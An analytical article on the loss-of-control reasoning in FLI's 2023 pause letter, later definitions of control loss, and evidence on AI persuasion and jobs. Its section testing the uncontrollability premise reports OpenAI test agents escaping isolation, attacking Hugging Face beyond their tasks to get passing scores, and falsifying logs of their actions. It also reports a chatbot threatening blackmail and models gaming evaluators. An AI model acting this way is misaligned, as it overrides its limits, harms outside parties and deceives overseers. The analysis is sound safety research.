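# Loss-of-Control Premises in the 2023 Open Letter for a Six-Month Pause on Giant AI Experiments

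## The letter and what it asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its central request is that, for at least six months, all artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced GPT-4 about a week before the letter's date of 22 March 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, as it became known, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and winner of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the entrepreneur Elon Musk; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

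FLI gave several reasons for a pause. Some concern propaganda and jobs, while another concerns people losing control of their civilisation. To judge these reasons, a reader needs to know roughly how companies build systems like GPT-4 and what a few terms mean.

### GPT-4 and how developers train a large model

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that US lawyers must pass, whereas its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It did worse on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, where its rating was below the 5th percentile. OpenAI also warned that the model made up facts,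 made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

Developers train such a program rather than write it line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or "weight". A language model such as GPT-4 has to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and, for the largest current models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result. For GPT-4, OpenAI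 used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training process rewards the outputs they prefer. No one writes down the rules by which the finished model will answer at any stage, which is why FLI could describe such models as black boxes.

The total number of calculations in this process is the model's training compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications. More compute has tended to give better models. It also lowers the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, regularly enough to forecast. OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to results from smaller models. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards a minimum of c as compute grows. OpenAI accurately predicted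 GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Predicting a model's loss does not establish what the model will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most of a set of programming problems, but reported that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, had worsened as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company withheld the model's size, training compute and details of its training method, citing competition and safety.

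### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at almost any mental task, though definitions vary in how much they require. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) requires only that the AI do most cognitive work as well as humans. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's page of answers to critics, describes AGI as "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all such tasks. In the body of the pause letter, FLI mentioned AGI only when citing a statement by OpenAI, and otherwise referred to systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a looser phrase.

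Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system that learns to give pleasing answers when its developers wanted true ones is misaligned, though perhaps harmlessly. The worry is that people could lose control of a far more capable system with the same kind of flaw.

Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions that depend on them. Official definitions are narrower, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is stricter, requiring one or more systems to operate outside anyone's control "with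 no clear path to regaining control". Neither definition covers a society that is able to shut down its AI systems but depends on them too much to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to that case by arguing that humans can lose control through AI's disruptive effects alone, without any AI gaining it.

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and how fast. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several that end in loss of control. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 model, ordinary training inadvertently produces misaligned systems, so the most straightforward route to advanced AI probably ends badly unless developers take specific countermeasures. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, attributed the danger to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

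Threat models of this kind differ most in speed. In a sudden takeover, one AI system or a group of them gains decisive power over humanity too quickly for people to notice and respond. In a gradual loss of control, human influence shrinks over years as decisions and work pass to AI, with no single decisive event. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a related distinction between "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which they do not. A sudden takeover is active almost by definition, but a gradual loss could be passive, since it could happen even if every system did what its owner told it to. A reader can therefore accept either threat model and reject the other.

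### The text, in order

The letter is about two pages long. FLI opened with the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It cited twelve books and papers in support, along with two press articles in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had acknowledged risks or urged caution. It then invoked the Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier set of guidelines under which people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources equal to its importance. FLI wrote that nobody was doing so, and that labs were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

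FLI then asked four questions. The first two were whether we should let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether we should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The third was whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" FLI did not answer them directly, but wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

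FLI then argued that developers should not build powerful AI systems until people can be confident that the effects will be good and the risks "will be manageable". It added that this confidence must be well justified and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

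The letter asked all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not put one in place quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out on the day the news spread that FLI had not defined a model's "power" or the method of verification. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* described a government moratorium as unlikely within six months.

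FLI also set out what should happen during the pause. Labs and independent experts should jointly write and adopt shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. Any system that met these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law. Research should turn to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned, among other qualities. In parallel, developers should work with policymakers to speed up the governance of AI, which at a minimum should include:

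- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
- watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical research on AI safety;
- institutions with the means to handle the economic and political disruption that FLI expected, "especially to democracy".

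The Future of Life Institute ended the letter optimistically, writing that humanity could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had, and that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies before, such as human cloning. On 12 April 2023, the institute followed the letter with policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

### What the letter did not ask for

The letter asked for a limited pause, though much of the public argument treated it as a call to stop AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. In its answers to critics, FLI repeated that it sought no ban on all AI research and development and no withdrawal of systems already on the market, and that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". GPT-4 could therefore stay in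 use, OpenAI could go on refining it, and any lab could train a less powerful model. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, describes the request in the same limited terms.

### Authors, dates and signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several nonprofit organisations that work on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories took no part in drafting and first learned of the letter when they were asked to sign it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) student paper based on contacts with 37 early signatories, adds that FLI approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. These early signatures gave the letter much of its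 authority, but they are evidence of support for the finished text as a whole and little evidence of which claims each signatory believed.

FLI was less neutral than the letter's list of signatories. MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both signatories, helped found the institute. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described FLI as a nonprofit that Musk funded and advised. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* put his 2015 donation at $10 million. Employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

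The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI had placed it under a press embargo, and news coverage came around 29 March. The release went badly because someone shared the text on social media before the embargo lifted, while anyone could still add a name to the signature form. False entries appeared for Altman, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Aguirre told Brandon Gorrell of the outlet Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks, yet Altman's name then appeared again. On the forum LessWrong, commenters under *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* complained that FLI had displayed names before verifying them. FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up, and said it had confirmed the prominent names directly with the people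 themselves.

An early draft also contained a factual error. It asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", and Wired initially quoted that wording. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text omits the phrase.

Counts of the letter's signatures vary by date and source. On 29 March 2023 Kahn reported more than 1,100. In answers to critics dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, though it kept updating that page and the numbers may be later than its date. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, relaying British coverage of 1 April, gave about 1,800 signatures in all. Vice reported more than 30,000 within days of the launch, but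 FLI's own copy of 5 May shows 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec's paper, from June 2023, gives over 50,000, well above the 31,810 that FLI's page had reached by August 2026. The higher figures may include names that FLI had not checked.

No lab paused in response. The Guardian (2023) reported on 21 September, six months after the letter was published, that the letter had failed to secure a halt, and Tegmark told the newspaper he had not expected it to stop the companies. On the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that AI corporations "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up.

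## What losing control meant in the letter

Two of FLI's four questions concern control: whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The first is about creating a new kind of mind and how it might affect people's place in the world, while the second is about a condition that people could end up in by any route. FLI defined neither "control" nor "our civilization" and attached no footnote to either question, so readers have to infer the meaning from the wording and from what FLI wrote elsewhere.

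### The four verbs

"Outnumber" describes the outcome that requires the least advanced technology. Once developers have trained a model, another copy needs only the computing power to run it, while a human expert needs years of training and cannot pass on her skill by copying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why investors would prefer firms that run on AI. The numbers are already large. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, for one set of experiments in July 2026. The number of copies matters for human control when they do work that people used to do, or when they act together. A large number is not enough by itself, since microchips have outnumbered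 people for decades without taking control.

"Outsmart" can mean that AI thinks better than people, or that it beats them in a contest by being cleverer. Aguirre later wrote of the first possibility in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, describing AGI as a new species of intelligence more capable than humans. For a sudden takeover, AI would also have to beat people in a contest, which requires the ability to plan. GPT-4 did not have that ability to the degree needed. Struckman and Kupiec quote Russell's view that it was limited in forming and carrying out complex plans, although he thought it hard to say that later releases would have the same limits.

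To "obsolete" people is to make them economically redundant. An AI system could do this just by doing their work well enough and more cheaply. It need not be smarter than the best humans, and it could be perfectly obedient. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, as when a calculator does the arithmetic but a person decides which sum is worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can increasingly do both kinds of task, which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

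"Replace" could refer to succession or to extinction. In a succession, AI would decide what happens while people lived on, perhaps in comfort. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not specify in the letter which it meant. Three weeks later, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), it warned of AI systems that might pursue goals with almost no regard for people's rights, their safety or, "in the most harrowing scenarios", their survival. FLI therefore had extinction in mind as the worst case. The Future of Life Institute Podcast later introduced Aguirre's essay with the claim that unchecked development of smarter-than-human, autonomous systems will "almost inevitably lead to human replacement". That claim is much stronger than the letter's "might eventually", but it is just as unclear about what would happen to people.

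None of the four verbs in FLI's question implies the others. Cheap software could make clerks obsolete without outsmarting anyone, and a superintelligent system could outsmart everyone even if it were the only one. On a strict reading, the "and" limits the question to minds that do all four. Most readers probably took the verbs as a series of increasingly serious possibilities, any one of which would be reason enough to hesitate.

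### The argument in numbered steps

FLI did not set out a formal argument, but a reader can assemble one from the letter's sentences:

1. Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful AI systems.
2. These systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.
3. Labs keep building more powerful ones, because they are racing each other.
4. Therefore, if the labs carry on, people risk losing control of their civilisation.

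Because the conclusion is only about risk, FLI had to show a credible path to the bad outcome, but not that the outcome was likely. The argument is still missing a step, because "control" first means a developer's ability to steer one model and later means a society's ability to steer itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that writers on the subject often imply that losing the first leads to losing the second, even though it is not always clear how this would happen.

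Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. Its developers had not intended this, so in one sense they did not control it. In another sense they did, because they could have switched it off and no institution depended on it.

FLI's letter includes neither of the two premises that could fill the gap. The first is that more capable systems, if still uncontrolled, will act against people's wishes on a scale that people cannot reverse. The second is that people will come to depend on AI so heavily that they no longer control their economies and governments. The second hardly needs the claim that AI is uncontrollable, since dependence on well-behaved systems would be enough.

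The uncontrollability premise combines three claims, about understanding, prediction and control, which were not equally strong in 2023. Nobody could explain in detail why GPT-4 gave the answers it gave. The claim about prediction was only partly right, since OpenAI had accurately forecast the model's loss but not all of its capabilities. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4 whenever it liked but could not guarantee what the model would write, so whether the claim about control was true depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute used a softer phrase, "potentially uncontrollable", and applied it to the super-powerful systems that labs might build next. This is the better premise because it is easier to believe and supports a conclusion about risk almost as well.

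A further assumption links "human-competitive" systems to minds that could outsmart us. On the same page, FLI wrote that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but admitted that it might be wrong. Without that assumption, the argument still supports the claim that AI could "outnumber" us and perhaps make us "obsolete", but it falls well short of showing that AI could take over.

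### No speed, no deception, no decisive event

The only word about time in the two questions is "eventually", which could mean five years or fifty. FLI used urgent language elsewhere in the letter, but to describe how fast the labs were moving, not how soon the harm would arrive. The "untruth" in the letter is propaganda in people's information channels, and the letter doesn't mention AI systems deceiving anyone about their aims, including their developers. It also doesn't describe an escape from a laboratory, a weapon, or a particular day on which power changes hands. FLI didn't claim in the letter that the nonhuman minds would want anything, but it did raise the possibility of systems pursuing goals, "either human- or self-assigned", in *Policymaking in the Pause*.

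The wording therefore fits both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control. "Outsmart" and "replace" could describe the abrupt catastrophe that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had long predicted, while "obsolete" could describe a slow growth in dependence. This breadth presumably made the letter easier to sign for people with either worry.

The letter also left unclear what the pause would do about each danger. If the danger is that a single system will seize power, limiting the next system's capabilities addresses the cause directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control, by contrast, as caused by many agents, and places much of the remedy after development, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. A pause in training would affect these only indirectly, and FLI's proposal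 would have left GPT-4 on sale throughout. FLI's request for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption addressed them more directly.

### Three test cases

Suppose that an AI system copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach, acquires money and weapons, and successfully resists every government's attempts to stop it. This is loss of control under both of FLI's questions, even if the system governs kindly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates the question of whether AI systems would gain power from the question of whether humans would then lose it. By power he means, roughly, things like money that help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of aim. AI systems could hold a great deal of money in a growing economy while people kept enough to run their own affairs. The system in the first example is out of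 control because no government can stop it, and its wealth alone would not make it so.

Suppose instead that nobody seizes control, but companies hand their purchasing, hiring and investment decisions to AI because it decides better. Households do the same with their savings, and ministries with their budgets. Every system does what its owner asks, and thirty years later people make hardly any important decisions. They are obsolete in FLI's sense and, on the succession reading, largely replaced. It is harder to say whether they have lost control, because they chose each step and arguably exercised control throughout. The most useful test is whether they could take the decisions back without unbearable disruption. If so, they have only delegated; otherwise they have lost control of their civilisation in any ordinary sense, even though no AI system ever disobeyed. FLI's phrasing, "Should we",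 fits this case badly, because nobody is ever asked to decide on the change as a whole.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects roughly this outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users. He thinks people would voluntarily give AIs more and more power until the AIs controlled the future, and he doubts that humans would survive that for long. A commenter on the essay at the forum LessWrong thought the problem would be addressed fairly directly if everyone had an obedient AI to represent their interests and guard their property. They disagree partly about whether everyone would get such an AI and partly about whether having one would be enough.

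In the last case, one company builds AI that obeys it completely and uses it to rule. FLI's phrase covers this case if "our" civilisation means one that belongs to all of us, since almost everyone has lost control, but not if "our" means human as opposed to machine, since humans are still in charge, even if there are only a dozen of them. FLI's other writings suggest the narrower reading. A page from the Future of Life Institute (2015) describes oppressive governments that use superintelligent systems, and a difficult economic transition, as "fairly separate from the superintelligence control problem". In *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI listed the concentration of power in a few unelected corporations separately from AI systems that pursue dangerous goals. In the letter, FLI also calls for AI that is "aligned" and "loyal" without specifying to whom, although an AI loyal only to its owner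 would make this case easier to bring about.

Of the three cases, only the seizure of power depends on the numbered argument's premise that nobody can control these systems. The voluntary handover needs only capable AI that keeps improving, and the company's rule requires the premise to be false, at least for the company. The phrase "loss of control of our civilization" therefore covers more dangers than FLI's argument supports.

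### Later and more exact accounts

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, supplies the reasoning needed for the voluntary handover argument. In it, Kulveit and colleagues describe "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization", which is close to FLI's wording. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, partly because people steer them through votes, strikes and consumer choices, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so firms have to sell what people want to buy. States educate their citizens and grant them rights partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

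If AI does the work, this dependence ends. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more of them. In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. This process could happen without AI systems seeking power together or their abilities jumping suddenly. Making each system do what its designer intends would not prevent it either.

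The argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about where it leads. It depends on AI becoming cheaper and better than people at nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption shared by these accounts, sometimes without being stated. People would also still have votes and property in the early stages, and might use them to resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would weaken those defences too. That is plausible, but it is the least certain part of their case, and the claim that the loss would be permanent depends on it.

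Aguirre states the thesis of *Control Inversion*, a 2025 study for FLI, in its subtitle: the superintelligent agents companies are racing to create "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, a company could not stably rule through obedient AI, because the power its owners expected to gain would pass to the machine. The third case would then become something like the first. This would restore the link between controlling AI systems and controlling a civilisation, but only for superintelligence, a much higher level than the letter's "human-competitive" systems. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Aguirre's complaint that a handful of corporations are gambling with everyone's future at "odds unknown". Much like the letter's claim, this is a claim about risk under ignorance.

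Official definitions, by contrast, have become narrower. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which applies when AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The seizure of power meets this definition. The company's rule does not, because the company controls the systems, and neither does the voluntary handover, because each system stays under its owner's control. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and covers risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter on systemic risks. The definition does not require extinction, however. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that an irreversible loss could also leave people alive but marginal, which again allows the succession reading of "replace".

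In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They exclude human disempowerment from the scale because it is too uncertain. That is reasonable for emergency planners, who need an event to respond to, but it leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A narrow definition can still allow for gradual loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, which also uses graded levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, judges that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually.

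### Testing the uncontrollability premise

In 2023 the evidence that nobody could control these systems was largely evidence that nobody understood them. Russell reported that a researcher who had studied GPT-4 had "no idea" whether it had internal goals. The remark is second-hand, and not knowing whether a model has goals is not evidence that it has any. The remark does support the claim that nobody understood these systems, but it shows little about whether anyone could control them, since an operator can control a machine without knowing how it works.

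Experiments since then help explain why developers cannot assume that a model has the goals they meant to give it. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. In another experiment, human feedback rewarded answers that convinced evaluators, so AI systems became better at persuading them that answers were right without getting more answers right.

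In July 2026 a failure of control occurred outside such small experiments. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have been looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

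METR's evidence is good but has some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and received more than a thousand transcripts. They had to use AI tools for much of the reading, though METR says these tools are often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI published its own report in August, based partly on METR's work, but METR did not check that report's claims. METR also did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, both of which OpenAI had described at a security conference.

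This is far better evidence than the remark about GPT-4 for the premise that developers cannot reliably control their systems. A leading lab had put restrictions on agents, and hundreds of them worked together to get around those restrictions. It also gives some substance to the word "outnumber", because METR found that the agents reached goals as a group that none could have reached alone. METR's account gives no sign that the agents were pursuing power over people, or anything beyond a passing score.

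A containment failure in a test, however, falls short of losing control of a civilisation. The agents took over no institution, and their activity declined once many of their runs had ended. Regaining control was neither impossible nor, so far as METR's account shows, extremely costly, so the incident falls outside the 2026 report's definition. On the Apollo scale it looks like a deviation. Some definitions would include it. Stix and colleagues quote a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that counts an AI system operating "beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Stix and colleagues warn that applying the term to lesser events will raise false alarms and encourage scepticism about real loss of control.

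The reply is correct about July 2026. It is less effective against the letter, in which FLI claimed only that there was a risk and that it would grow with more powerful systems. If FLI was right, we should expect to see failures like this one first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, repeats that present capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites their report for this, so it is not a new judgement that takes the attack into account. The Consensus adds that people could also cause a loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly agentic systems.

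How much harm agents like OpenAI's could do depends heavily on where people deploy them. Bengio and colleagues name three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same behaviour would be far more dangerous in an agent authorised to move a bank's money or run part of a power grid. They also conclude that there is still too little evidence to determine whether, and how, the behaviour of today's systems would scale up to a loss of control, the step FLI left out in 2023.

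## Propaganda, job loss and unelected decision-makers

FLI's first two questions, about propaganda and jobs, concern harms that could happen even if every AI system stayed under its owner's control. The same is true of its complaint about "unelected tech leaders". A reader who finds talk of nonhuman minds far-fetched can still share all three worries. But FLI's main remedy was to pause training, and systems that companies had already released might still cause these harms.

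### Propaganda and untruth

FLI did not explain in the letter how machines would flood people's information channels. The usual explanation is that propagandists once had to pay people to write propaganda and argue with strangers. A language model can do both at very little cost and adapt its message to each reader.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, disputed this account in March 2023 in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to get in front of people. Open models good enough to write it had been around for a while, yet Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no prominent use of them for disinformation. They worried more about careless use by people who meant no harm. Language models produce plausible statements, whether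 true or not, and people tend to rely too much on automated systems. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

A halt at GPT-4 would not have stopped propagandists or careless editors from spreading untruths with the models they already had. The Future of Life Institute partly conceded this in *Policymaking in the Pause*, writing that AI systems could already create misinformation and authentic-looking fakes, but it argued that the pace of development would make the problem significantly worse. The case for a pause therefore depends on how much more harm a better model would do than GPT-4.

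Some evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the humans did. In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional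 canvassers raised the share donated by 6.6 percentage points, and AI raised it by 21.3.

The advantage seems to come largely from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's lead vanished when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, but by then the debaters had also been coached by the AI that beat them. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims did so less well (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and a participant's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. This supports FLI's worry about "untruth", although accuracy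 varied widely and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

Every AI persuader in these experiments was newer than the original GPT-4, and Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, consistently did best. Continued training therefore probably made AI more persuasive. But if AI's lead comes from writing a lot quickly, GPT-4 could already have achieved much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a study of GPT-4, which suggested that AI could match ordinary online workers at persuasion. A cap on training would have held back the most persuasive models but left cheap, adequate ones in use.

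The experiments also do not refute Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. The researchers paid people to talk for 15 minutes, which a propagandist cannot easily arrange, and they accept that reach can matter more than persuasiveness when the audience is large. Among 2,782 participants who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

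The evidence from elections is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, and reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These sources are good evidence that campaigns use AI this way, but they do not establish that AI has changed the result of an election. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for higher-stakes decisions, such as choosing a candidate.

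### Jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"

FLI literally asked about AI doing all the jobs, which requires something close to AGI. Its question also covers a more modest outcome, in which companies give certain tasks to AI and employ fewer people to do them. This requires only systems that are good at those tasks.

Kapoor and Narayanan considered it speculative that AI would automate away all jobs. They thought FLI had taken GPT-4's exam results at face value, although tests designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. They expected AI tools to shift power from workers to a few companies. Their examples were artists whose work developers had used without credit or payment, and workers who were paid less than $2 an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT.

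The most detailed evidence on job losses comes from US payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using a score from Eloundou and colleagues, whose paper FLI cited in the letter. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

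Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to assist their own work.

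That pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it is, and some of their own checks weaken the result. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from about 18 percentage points to 9 when they account for how many graduates each occupation employs. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in the national American Community Survey, and the survey gap could be due to chance.

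Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as a rival explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has reason to prefer experienced people. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do at home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries, from 2017 to 2025. On its own, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

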